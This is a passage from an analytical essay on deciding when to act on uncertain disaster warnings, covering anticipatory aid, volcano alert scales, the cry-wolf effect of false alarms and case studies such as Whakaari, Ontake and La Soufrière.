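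Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) compared equal lump sums paid before and after flooding in north-east Nigeria. Households that got the money before the flooding took more precautions and invested more in productive assets, but didn't spend significantly more on food in the short term. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters* (Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert, 2025) studied herders in Mongolia facing a forecast of extreme winter weather. Cash made no significant difference across the whole sample, but among herders who had started with smaller herds, it led to larger herds and more food from their own animals about seven months later.

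In Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end?*, Alex Humphrey and Jon Kurtz of the aid agency Mercy Corps try to explain the pattern. They argue that early cash protects livelihoods when the threat to them is severe, the payment is large enough, and there is something obvious to buy or do in time. Otherwise, they conclude, early cash is mostly the same aid delivered sooner. The Nigerian households received $400 and could reinforce their shelters. In Somalia, a single lump sum before a drought reduced livestock losses, while instalments didn't. Their explanation fits these results, but they had only a handful of studies, which differed in many other ways.

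The measured benefits of paying early are therefore modest. The extra cost may be modest too, because an agency that would otherwise pay the same household later loses money mainly when the forecast is wrong. Deciding whether to pay early is much easier than deciding whether to evacuate a town.

### A trigger that worked in Honduras

In March 2026, the UN's emergency fund released $4 million for Honduras based on a forecast, to protect up to 65,000 people in two of the country's departments. By August the government had declared an emergency in 75 municipalities, and the spring crop had failed almost completely across the Dry Corridor, a drought-prone strip of Central America. On 22 September, with the second planting failing too, the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people, Roberts reports.

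This warning triggered funding six months before the emergency appeal, but the plan covered at most 12 per cent of the people who later needed help. At the plan's rate of about $62 a person, covering all of them would have cost some $33 million, which donors would have had to commit before the forecast arrived. Officials can use the cost-loss rule to decide when to act, but someone still has to decide how large a disaster to prepare for. Setting aside more money for a possible drought leaves less to feed people who are already hungry.

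### Where the rule breaks down

A trigger can fire in the wrong place. *From forecasts to action*, a summary by RWI, the German institute that ran the trial, reports that risk models predicted a medium to very high risk of extreme conditions before the Mongolian winter of 2020–21, but these occurred in only a third of the study region. If an agency has to protect three districts to help the one that is hit, it pays three times as much to prevent the same loss, and a threshold of 5 per cent rises to 15. Pople and colleagues note that misdirected cash still goes to poor people, so it isn't entirely wasted, but a needless evacuation has no similar benefit. Christian and colleagues chose all their recipients before the floods, so their trial can't show how many more of the right people an agency would reach by waiting.

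The rule also needs a probability, and often nobody has a reliable one. Forecasters can check their probabilities against outcomes for a river that floods regularly, but not for a volcano that last killed people 140 years ago. INGEOMINAS cited a one-in-four record for earthquakes like those at Ruiz, but that figure did not indicate when an eruption would come, and an evacuation costs more every week it lasts. AI developers who set capability thresholds have even less evidence, because there is no record of comparable catastrophes.

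A rough estimate is sometimes enough. If the threshold for acting is 5 per cent and the experts' estimates range from 10 to 50 per cent, the mayor should act without waiting for them to agree. If the estimates range from 1 to 30 per cent, the rule doesn't settle whether to act, and it makes more sense to take the cheap steps and pay for better monitoring.

The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, which suits a road authority that grits dozens of times a winter. It suits catastrophic losses less well, because a town destroyed by a mudflow has no later years in which to break even. Richardson shows that people who especially want to avoid a large loss should act at a lower probability than C/L. But this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. If the loss is a million times the cost of acting, the threshold is one in a million, and no forecaster can tell that probability from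 one in ten million. Almost any frightening story would then justify action, even when two stories call for opposite actions, so officials would have to judge the warnings by the evidence behind them.

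## Do alert levels lead to earlier action?

Few mayors can interpret a seismograph, and many would not know how to respond to a 5 per cent chance of an eruption. Most volcano observatories therefore summarise the danger as an alert level, which is one step on a fixed public scale. Many countries introduced such scales in the decade after one was used at Pinatubo in 1991. It is hard to tell whether they get people out of danger sooner, because researchers have mostly studied when scientists raise the level, and much less what people do afterwards.

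### What a level means

The main choice in designing a scale is whether its levels describe the volcano or tell people what to do. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, contrast the American and New Zealand scales, which don't advise people on what to do, with the Japanese scale, which does.

| | United States | New Zealand | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Levels** | Normal, advisory, watch, warning | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
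| **Basis** | Activity and the hazard it poses | Current activity | Area in danger and what people there should do |
| **Example** | Watch: an eruption is more likely, or one is under way but poses little danger | Level 2: moderate to heightened unrest | Level 3: keep away from the volcano; residents stand by |
| **Advice on action** | Issued separately | Issued separately | Part of the scale |

New Zealand deliberately left advice out of its volcanic alert levels. GNS Science, the research agency that sets the level, is responsible for the science, and emergency managers for the response. Potter, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of the scale and sat in on the meetings where scientists chose levels. The scientists thought that describing the volcano was quicker and left less room for subjective judgement,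 but some users found it hard to decide what to do from a description.

The scale doesn't forecast eruptions either. Potter, Scott and colleagues (2017) explain in *Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning Systems* that if level 2 meant "eruption expected within the next two weeks", scientists couldn't use it for a volcano that was very restless but not expected to erupt that soon. Forecasts go in the bulletins that accompany the level. Some users told Potter and colleagues that they often skipped the bulletin if the level hadn't changed, so they could have missed a forecast of an imminent eruption.

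Until 2014, New Zealand's most active volcanoes had only one alert level for unrest. One scientist complained, "There's nowhere to go until it erupts." A revision in July of that year added a second unrest level.

A descriptive scale can still rise late by design. On 20 October 2026 an observation flight found that Whakaari/White Island, a volcano off New Zealand's North Island, was steadily emitting ash. Scientists raised the alert level from 2 to 3 the next day, according to News Wire's *White Island erupting ash as New Zealand volcano alert rises to 3* (2026). They could hardly have raised it earlier, because level 3 means that a minor eruption is in progress. Anyone waiting for level 3 before leaving would have had to leave during an eruption. GeoNet's *Volcanic Activity Bulletins* record that the level returned to 2 after observers had seen no sign of eruption since 29 October.

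### One scale for every American volcano

In 2006 the US Geological Survey replaced three local volcano alert scales with one for hazards on the ground, and adopted a four-colour code for aircraft at all its observatories. The colour code came from Alaska, where a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines after flying through ash from Redoubt volcano in 1989. Pilots cross several countries in a day and need orange to mean the same thing in each, so the code became an international standard. The ground scale gave national agencies consistent terms, standard messages and a single map of every volcano's status.

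People who dealt with a single volcano gained less. Fearnley and Beaven drew on 93 interviews with scientists and users at the five US observatories, conducted between 2007 and 2009. Interviewees described a pilot from Alaska who heard that Kilauea, in Hawaii, was at orange and expected to be diverted around an ash cloud. But Kilauea's plume was so small that only low-level flights nearby had to avoid it. Orange covers both a volcano that may be about to explode and one that is already erupting fairly harmlessly. Kilauea's constant eruption kept it at orange at the time, and users worried that people would stop paying attention.

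The standard scale also leaves out some hazards that matter locally, such as volcanic gas and mudflows, so several observatories built separate alert systems for them. A town in Armero's position would need the mudflow alert at least as much as the volcano's alert level.

Much of the useful communication still happened outside the scale. When the level changed, staff first telephoned the main local agencies in an agreed order to explain why, then sent out the written notice. *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011) concluded that local conditions led observatories to apply the standard scale in non-standard ways. The interviews are good evidence of how people used the scale, but they can't show whether warnings came earlier after 2006.

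### How often does the level rise in time?

*An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared alert levels with the start dates of 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. It tracked the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended, and sorted the results into five patterns.

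| Pattern | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed** | It never rose | 75 | 39% |
| **Too late** | It first rose after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| **Premature** | It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| **Almost** | It rose beforehand, but not far enough | 28 | 14% |
| **Timely** | It rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

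Winson and colleagues count "almost" and "timely" as appropriate, which makes 19 per cent of eruptions. They call this "disconcertingly low".

Winson and colleagues also give a much more favourable figure of 55 per cent. This counts as correct the roughly 58 alerts, a third of the total, that came during unrest that didn't lead to an eruption within 30 days. These would usually count as false alarms, but reports from the time showed that the unrest was real.

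The figure also rises because the 19 per cent is a share of eruptions, while the 55 per cent is a share of alerts and so leaves out the 75 eruptions for which nobody raised the level. Including them lowers the share to about 38 per cent. Even this may be too high, because nobody knows how many periods of unrest passed without either an alert or an eruption.

A level 2 alert with no eruption is accurate if level 2 means only that the volcano is restless, but if it means that people should leave their homes, they left for an eruption that didn't happen.

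The 19 per cent looks less damning given that most of the eruptions were small. Volcanologists rate size on the volcanic explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8, and 154 of the 194 eruptions scored 2 or less. Only 3 per cent of these 154 had a timely alert, and many of the smallest eruptions are puffs of ash or steam explosions that give almost no sign beforehand. About 30 per cent of the eruptions that scored 3 or more had an appropriate alert, which is still a poor record for those most likely to threaten towns.

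Better instruments seem to help. The share judged appropriate was 14 per cent at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and 43 per cent at those with three or four and a fuller set of other instruments. The scales themselves may also cause some of the failures. Once a New Zealand volcano was at its only unrest level, scientists could not raise the alert further until it erupted, however worried they were.

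The study measures alerts and doesn't record whether anyone evacuated. The timing of an alert may not show how well people were protected. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, scientists kept the volcano below the highest alert level even while it sent up ash columns of seven to ten kilometres, because the ash posed little risk to people on the ground. They waited until a lava dome was likely to collapse, so that the evacuation would match the danger. A study of alert dates could count this delay against the observatory, though it may have spared people a needless evacuation.

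### Japan's published criteria

In September 2014, Mount Ontake in central Japan erupted and killed 63 people. The Japan Meteorological Agency had not raised the alert level because the signs were weaker than those before the volcano's 2007 eruption. Takagi and Yamasato report in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* that the agency began revising and publishing the alert-level criteria for each volcano in 2016, and that its staff now follow them strictly.

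The agency sets its criteria cautiously. Suppose a volcano has erupted three times, and daily earthquake counts peaked at 60, 70 and 30 before those eruptions. The agency would set the threshold for level 2 at 30 a day, even if the volcano had once had 40 in a day without erupting. About half the volcanoes on the scale have never erupted under observation. For these, the agency may borrow criteria from a similar volcano or use the most abnormal reading on record.

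Takagi and Yamasato checked the warnings from December 2007 to March 2025, counting a warning each time the level rose from 1 to 2 or higher. They found 14 hits, 45 false alarms and 10 misses, and combined them into a threat score:

threat score = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect forecaster scores 1. The formula ignores periods when no alert was raised and no eruption followed, so long quiet periods don't raise the score. Japan's average was 14/69, or 0.20. Finley's tornado forecasts from the 1880s score 0.23 by the same formula, though tornadoes and eruptions aren't equally hard to predict.

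Takagi and Yamasato's 0.20 and the 19 per cent that Winson and colleagues found measure different things, although Takagi and Yamasato call them consistent. The 19 per cent is the share of eruptions that had an appropriate alert beforehand. The nearest Japanese equivalent is 14 out of 24, or 58 per cent, but the comparison isn't strict, because Takagi and Yamasato counted periods of unrest rather than individual eruptions, and one step up the alert scale was enough for a hit.

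That hit rate came with many false alarms, which made up 45 of the 59 warnings (76 per cent). This may well be acceptable, because a move to level 2 usually means closing only the area around the crater. Since 14 of the 59 warnings were followed by an eruption, closures are worthwhile if each costs less than about 24 per cent of the loss it would prevent in an eruption. Closing a hiking trail probably meets that test if it keeps climbers away from falling rock, but evacuating a town might not.

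Published criteria can still fail when a volcano does something new. Asamayama, one of Japan's best-monitored volcanoes, had two small eruptions in August 2019 without its usual signs, and the alert level was still 1 when the first began. Takagi and Yamasato later found a different pattern of earthquakes in the data, and the agency added it to the criteria in 2024. The new rule would have given 75 hours' notice of the first eruption. But Takagi and Yamasato chose its thresholds by trial and error to fit those two eruptions, so this result is no evidence that the rule will predict the next one.

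### Who should choose the level?

In most countries volcanologists choose the alert level, and they consider more than the volcano's condition. Fearnley found that wider social and environmental risks played a key role in American decisions, and Potter and colleagues observed much the same in New Zealand. Scientists there who agreed about a volcano's condition could still vote for different levels when it was close to the boundary between two. Some hesitated to vote for the higher level because they feared a false alarm, while others voted for it as a precaution.

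Papale, in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, accepts that alert levels prompt action but objects to this. Volcanoes don't change in steps, so Papale argues that the levels are useful only because people act on them, and that a scientist who raises the level therefore makes a public decision without a public mandate. Papale would have scientists give only probabilities, with their uncertainties, and let officials set the thresholds for action. The paper makes exceptions for aircraft and for thinly populated volcanoes, where diverting or leaving causes so little disruption that a small probability justifies it.

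This would make the cost-loss rule much easier to apply, since an official can weigh a probability such as "8 per cent this week" against the cost of evacuating, but not a level such as "watch". However, it requires probabilities that scientists can defend, and Papale admits that most observatories have no experts in statistics. Social pressure could also still affect the estimates, because a scientist who fears a false alarm can lower one from 8 per cent to 4 as easily as vote against a higher level. In Italy the civil protection department already makes the formal decision, but Papale suspects that the scientists who advise it still weigh the social consequences.

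Fearnley had recommended that scientists and officials decide on levels together. Fearnley and Beaven defend this approach against Papale, arguing that scientists can't and shouldn't stick purely to science when they explain a danger to officials. Their interviews suggest that regular contact helps. An official in the Cascades, the volcanic range of the American north-west, was frustrated that scientists had spent time in 2004 debating the wording of a statement, when "we just need to know that something has changed". Users also reported that observatories were under pressure to wait for more certainty before issuing an alert, because it counted as a formal warning in law. Observatories could telephone sooner because a call didn't count as a formal warning.

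One weakness of joint decisions is that officials bring their own fear of blame. The Colombian officials who called the 1985 hazard map too alarmist probably wouldn't have voted for a higher alert level. The interviews also come from a single country and record what people thought of the system. They don't compare warnings that officials helped decide with warnings that scientists issued alone.

Winson and colleagues are more concerned with how readily scientists raise the level. Missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones 151 to 5, and they urge observatories to raise levels "freely" while the science is still uncertain. But their "premature" group includes only volcanoes that did erupt later. Adding the roughly 58 alerts that no eruption followed makes the comparison 151 to about 63, which still favours raising the level sooner, but less strongly. The advice is most convincing where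 responding causes little disruption. If a level triggers the evacuation of a city, following the advice would mean evacuating people while the science is still uncertain. Papale cites the advice as evidence that scientists who set levels are really deciding on actions.

Japan combines parts of all three proposals. Councils of local officials, volcanologists and others agree in advance on eruption scenarios, hazard maps and evacuation areas, and the agency's staff then apply the published criteria. Papale considers Japan an extreme case of scientists deciding for society. That seems a little unfair, since local officials help to choose the actions and the staff largely carry out what was agreed. This is probably the best of these arrangements for a volcano with a good record of past eruptions. But half of Japan's monitored volcanoes have no such record, so their criteria are partly guesswork.

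### Tours at level 2

Whakaari/White Island is privately owned, and by 2017 about 25,000 tourists and tour staff were visiting each year. On 9 December 2019 it erupted while 47 people were there. Twenty-two died and 25 were injured, most of them seriously (RNZ, 2025).

The volcano was at level 2, the highest level on New Zealand's scale for a volcano that isn't erupting. By the standards of Winson and colleagues, the scientists had done reasonably well, since the level was already above normal before a small eruption of a kind that often gives little warning. But tours continued. Annie Lu, a tourist who was severely burned, testified that the organisers "mentioned level two but said it was nothing to worry about", according to SBS's *'Astonishing failures'*.

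The alert scale did not require anyone to cancel a trip. Two years before the eruption, Potter and colleagues had advised users to work out what information each decision needed, rather than simply tie their responses to changes in the level. That is sensible advice for an emergency manager with a contingency plan. It works less well for a company that loses money whenever it cancels, because without a rule the company can treat any level short of an eruption as permission to sail. During the inquest in September 2026, the industry site Tourism Ticker ran a headline that an operator had "over-relied" on the alert levels in going ahead with tours. A former operator said that tours should probably have stopped after an eruption in 2016. Anna Adams, the lawyer for bereaved families and survivors, has asked whether it was ever appropriate to run tours at level 2.

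Scientists had raised Whakaari's alert level before it erupted, but no action was attached to the level. In Japan, level 2 means staying away from the crater, and a similar rule would have stopped the crater tours on Whakaari that day. Such a rule works only if scientists raise the level in time. Ontake's alert levels had actions attached, but 63 people died there because scientists hadn't raised the level.

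If level 2 had required closing the island, New Zealand's scientists might also have been slower to use it, since some already hesitated over how people would respond. Published criteria would limit that delay, but would mean closing the island for long periods in which nothing happened. This could be a serious drawback, because level 2 doesn't always mean that scientists have detected strong unrest. In a later bulletin, GeoNet, which monitors the country's volcanoes, explained that the island was at level 2 partly because it had no working sensors to provide real-time data, and that activity could escalate "with little or no warning".

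## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Volcanologists in New Zealand, officials in Colombia, aid donors and perhaps, after H1N1, WHO have hesitated for fear of a false alarm. They worry partly about being blamed and partly that people will stop listening to warnings after false alarms. If people do stop listening, the low thresholds that the cost-loss rule recommends could lead them to ignore the warnings those thresholds trigger, because most alarms at those thresholds are false.

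### Three ways a false alarm could do harm

The cry wolf hypothesis is that a false alarm makes people less likely to protect themselves at the next, equally credible warning. Finding that many people ignored a second warning isn't enough to support it, because many people ignore the first one too. The next warning also has to be equally credible, because someone who is slow to respond to a siren whose alarms are false nine times in ten may be judging the odds sensibly.

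Officials can also react to false alarms, by raising their threshold for issuing a warning or waiting longer, which can leave residents with no warning. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, describes emergency agencies that are tempted to delay or play down a warning because they worry the public will tire of warnings. An agency that does this assumes the cry wolf hypothesis is true.

Finally, funders may stop paying for monitoring or early aid after false alarms. This effect has the least evidence. The donor officials Bailey interviewed were afraid of paying for a crisis that never came, but they were not reacting to a past false alarm.

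### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic laboratory experiments on false alarms, published in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that an electric shock was coming, gave them a series of warnings, and then cancelled the threat. When he threatened them again, they showed less fear, measured by signs such as heart rate. In some versions, volunteers could protect themselves at any point during three minutes of warnings, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

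People decide before much new evidence arrives, which suggests that they rely heavily on how much they already trust the source. But a lower heart rate doesn't show that someone would ignore an evacuation order, and volunteers awaiting a shock can't check the warning with a neighbour, as people often can in a real emergency.

A later experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), measured students' decisions about whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting had the lower expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 per cent. A computer advised the students each night. Its threshold for recommending salt differed between groups, and half of the groups also saw the probability of freezing. *Communicating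 Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for the 354 people in the analysis. The last two columns give the average expected cost per night of the students' own decisions.

| Computer advised salting at | False alarm ratio | Freezing nights missed, of 18 | Cost with advice only | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
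| **20%** | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| **30%** | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| **40%** | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The group with the most false alarms made the worst decisions, which fits the hypothesis. But raising the adviser's threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to the students' decisions, their trust or how closely they followed the advice. At 40 per cent they followed the advice less, probably because the adviser now missed most of the freezing nights. The experiment gives little support to Roulston and Smith's proposal to raise thresholds to keep people's trust.

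The false alarm ratios ranged only from 53 to 68 per cent, so the experiment can't show how people would respond if false alarms were rare. The students also had 60 nights of quick feedback, far more than a resident gets from tornado sirens.

### What happens in tornado country

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used that variation to test whether tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. They compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for differences such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Where the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher.

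That is a large effect, and deaths are the outcome that matters most. But Simmons and Sutter had no record of who took shelter. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can control only for measured differences.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 residents of 17 places, conducted within weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning. The study compared what people had done with their county's false alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. The estimates imply that when a county's ratio is ten percentage points higher, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fall by almost 40 per cent.

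Yet the same people hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. Asked how often they occurred, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Their ratings did not predict what they did. People may learn from false alarms without being able to report how many there were, or something else about those counties may explain the behaviour. With only 17 places, it is hard to tell which. The survey also covered only landlines, and its response rate was just 11 per cent.

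A much larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in an online survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39 per cent of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, when the true rate for their counties was about 87 per cent. These guesses did not correlate with the true rates, and the true rates did not predict whether people had taken protective action. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time, while 38 per cent agreed that it would make them second-guess future warnings.

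### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Trainor and colleagues asked people about an event a few weeks earlier, and Lim and colleagues relied partly on people's memories of older tornadoes and partly on what they expected to do. People tend to say they will act responsibly, so the 58 per cent figure is weak evidence of what they would do.

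Lim and colleagues also had less variation to work with. About 30 per cent of their respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been a false alarm. The average county had only about 13 warnings in that time, so one extra tornado could shift its false-alarm ratio by eight percentage points. A real effect could easily go undetected in data like these.

The official false alarm ratio may not match what residents experience. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a hit if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, but a family ten miles away may have seen only rain. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35 per cent described a warning issued without good reason, some of whom thought forecasters had lied. Nearly 7 per cent described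 a siren test or a malfunction.

How often people hear the alarm probably matters too. The students salting roads found out the outcome every night. Lim and colleagues also cite experiments in which people responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. Residents of a county with two or three tornado warnings a year have much less to learn from. Hurricane evacuations are rarer still, and most research on them has found little or no cry wolf effect. In a review that LeClerc cites, most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said or showed that they would evacuate again.

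Repeated warnings can tire people even without a false alarm. *Warning fatigue is not a myth*, Bushfire CRC's summary of Mackie's doctoral research in Australia, reports that fatigue was real but was highest at the start of the fire season and then declined. Mackie linked it to unofficial warnings, such as winter news stories about the summer ahead. Fire agencies would not have solved that problem by issuing fewer official warnings.

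The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for frequent alarms that require the same response each time. There is much less reason to think one needless evacuation will make residents refuse the next one.

### How officials have reacted

There is more direct evidence that false alarms change officials' behaviour. Since 2012, a smaller share of American tornado warnings have been false alarms, but forecasters have also missed more tornadoes and given less notice of the others. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasting skill had not changed, but forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning".

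Simmons told the newspaper that the change had merit, because tornadoes kill more people where false alarms are common. But his research with Sutter gives it only limited support. They estimated that false alarms and warning times affected casualties about equally, and concluded that trading one kind of error for the other would not save lives. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a tornado warning when they are undecided.

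### La Soufrière, 1976

La Soufrière is a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. After months of earthquakes, steam explosions began there on 8 July 1976, and thousands of people left on their own initiative. On 15 August, with the earthquakes intensifying, the prefect ordered everyone to leave the area around the volcano in the south of the island. About 74,000 people left, many of them for more than three months. The steam explosions continued into 1977, but no large eruption followed and the volcano killed nobody.

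The evacuation emptied Guadeloupe's administrative capital and disrupted its port and banana farms. A commonly cited estimate puts the total cost at about 60 per cent of the island's annual output.

French scientists argued about the danger in public. People still remembered the 1902 eruption of Mount Pelée on nearby Martinique, which had destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre and killed about 28,000. The scientists disagreed about whether fresh magma was rising under La Soufrière, as it had at Pelée, or hot rock was only boiling groundwater. Robert Brousse, a geologist, reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which pointed to magma. Claude Allègre, who directed the Paris institute responsible for monitoring the volcano, supported the evacuation. Haroun Tazieff, the institute's best-known volcanologist, insisted that the explosions were only steam and that the evacuation was unnecessary. Brousse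 turned out to have misidentified the glass. In November an international panel of scientists judged a dangerous eruption unlikely, and people began to go home. By then Tazieff had lost his post as the institute's head of volcanology.

Tazieff was right about the outcome but may still have been wrong about the evacuation. Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Analysis of Uncertain Eruption Precursors at La Soufrière Volcano*, asked experts how strongly each kind of evidence should count and combined their answers with the monitoring data from 1976. For 31 August, they estimated about a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and about a 40 per cent chance of a magmatic eruption or blast. At 40 per cent, evacuating was worthwhile if it cost less than 40 per cent of the loss it would prevent if the volcano erupted, and another disaster like Saint-Pierre would have killed tens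 of thousands. The experts knew how the crisis had ended, which may have influenced their answers, but hindsight would more likely have lowered the 40 per cent estimate than raised it.

The false alarm later discouraged Colombian officials at Armero, but people on another Caribbean island, St Vincent, were still willing to leave when its own volcano, also called Soufrière, erupted in April 1979. About 20,000 people evacuated and nobody died. They had seen the eruption begin, so this was an easier test of public trust than a forecast would have been.

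### Long Valley, 1982

Mammoth Lakes is a ski town in eastern California, on the edge of a large volcanic basin called the Long Valley Caldera. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area in May 1980. Surveyors then found that the middle of the caldera had risen by about 25 centimetres, which suggested that magma was moving below. In late May 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS) issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three alert levels. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story first, so many residents and local officials learned about the notice from the newspaper, just before a holiday weekend.

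The notice did not predict an eruption and nobody had to evacuate, but local people were furious. They blamed the agency for empty hotels and a fall in house prices, by some accounts of 40 per cent over the next few years. The county built a second road out of town, the Mammoth Scenic Loop, as an escape route.

The notice was probably only part of the cause. The United States was in a recession with very high mortgage rates, and another strong swarm of earthquakes hit the town in January 1983. Bernknopf, Brookshire and Thayer (1990) found in *Earthquake and Volcano Hazard Notices* that the official notices reduced investment and the perceived value of homes but did not affect the number of visitors. That fits the difference in risk, because a skier is exposed for a weekend and a homeowner for decades.

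In 1983 the USGS dropped its two lower alert levels and kept only the hazard warning, which left it with no formal way to express mild concern. During the 1990s its scientists worked with local officials on a new graded scale for Long Valley that tied each level to a planned response. When strong unrest returned in 1997, the alert level stayed at green, the lowest on the scale, and no eruption followed. Staying at green could reflect better calibration or greater reluctance to warn, and one case without an eruption isn't enough to tell which.

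The USGS expanded its monitoring at Long Valley after 1982 because the ground was still moving. This increase in funding is the opposite of what the third cry wolf effect would predict.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. One example is a hurricane that turns away from a city at the last moment. A forecaster may record the hurricane warning as a false alarm, even though the danger was real.

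In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to evaluate the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed, though those last two had made the same decisions as each other. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through similar storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same estimate of the chance of damage.

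*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), which they wrote with Matthew Cronin, found the same pattern for hurricanes. People who read that their home had escaped damage in earlier storms by chance were less likely to buy flood insurance or to evacuate. Telling participants the probability of damage did not remove the effect. They seemed to treat good luck in past storms as proof that the house was safe.

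A house that has stood through ten hurricanes may well be stronger than average, but it is a mistake to conclude the same from hurricanes that missed it.

The details of a near miss can reverse its effect on how much risk people take. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people who were told only that a storm had done no harm took more risks afterwards. People became more cautious if the story included a sign of how close the harm had come, such as a tree that crushed a neighbour's car. All of these choices were hypothetical, so it remains uncertain how long the effect would last among families paying for real insurance.

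### Which remedies have been tested?

Stating the probability has the best experimental support. In the road-salting task, it saved the students about $59 a night when the adviser used the correct threshold of 20 per cent, and it led them to follow the advice more often. Changing the threshold neither saved money nor increased compliance. In a similar game run by economists, forecasts worked best when they combined a probability with a recommendation.

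An earlier version of the salting task produced one important exception. Salting was the better choice when the chance of freezing was above 17 per cent, but between 17 and 23 per cent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast. They apparently thought a chance of around 20 per cent was too low to act on. Many disaster warnings concern probabilities in this range or below it, so officials would probably do better to give a recommendation along with the probability and explain why a small chance justifies it.

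*False Alarms and Near Misses* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, recommends explaining false alarms afterwards. It states that people's later response usually won't fall if they understand why an alarm was false, but it cites no study for this claim. LeClerc mentions research in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could recognise the cause. This is encouraging, but driving is very different from evacuating.

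Explaining the rule in advance has had little effect in experiments. In LeClerc's earlier experiment, students followed the computer's advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it. Telling them how the computer reached its advice, and that following it would benefit them in the long run, made no meaningful difference. The economists' game also produced little evidence that such an explanation could replace telling people the probability. These experiments didn't test an honest account from a known official after a specific false alarm, which might work better. The near-miss research suggests that such an account should describe how close the danger came, if it did come close.

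Nobody appears to have tested whether publishing a record of every forecast, both hits and misses, helps keep the public's trust. The National Weather Service measures its false alarm ratio, but Trainor and colleagues note that it doesn't actively tell the public the ratio or announce when a particular warning was false. Publicising the ratio could backfire at first, because people who believe that 39 per cent of warnings are false might take shelter less often if they learned that the figure was 87 per cent.

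The case for a public record is stronger for officials and funders. A town council that had seen several years of forecasts would find it harder to punish a forecaster for one false alarm. A complete record would also include events that came without a warning, which a forecaster afraid of false alarms has reason to overlook.

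## Who should have the power to act on a warning?

Fear of a false alarm is most harmful when the person who feels it also controls the response. Every warning involves someone who has the evidence, someone with the authority to order action, someone who bears the burden of that action, and someone who suffers if it comes late. A homeowner who smells smoke is all four, and leaves the house. In large disasters, these are usually different people.

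| Case | Held the evidence | Could order action | Would pay for it | Suffered from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Somalia, 2011** | FEWS NET and FSNAU | Agency headquarters and donor governments | Donor governments | Somali farmers and herders |
| **Armero, 1985** | INGEOMINAS and visiting scientists | Unclear: the regional committee sent alerts, but local staff had to act on them | The national government and evacuated residents | Residents |
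| **Ebola, 2014** | WHO's Africa staff, health ministries and MSF | WHO's director-general for the alarm, governments for the response | Donors, and the affected countries through lost trade | West African patients, families and health workers |
| **Pinatubo, 1991** | PHIVOLCS and USGS | PHIVOLCS for the alert level, governors and commanders for evacuations | The Philippine and US governments, and evacuees | Aeta villagers, townspeople and people at Clark Air Base |

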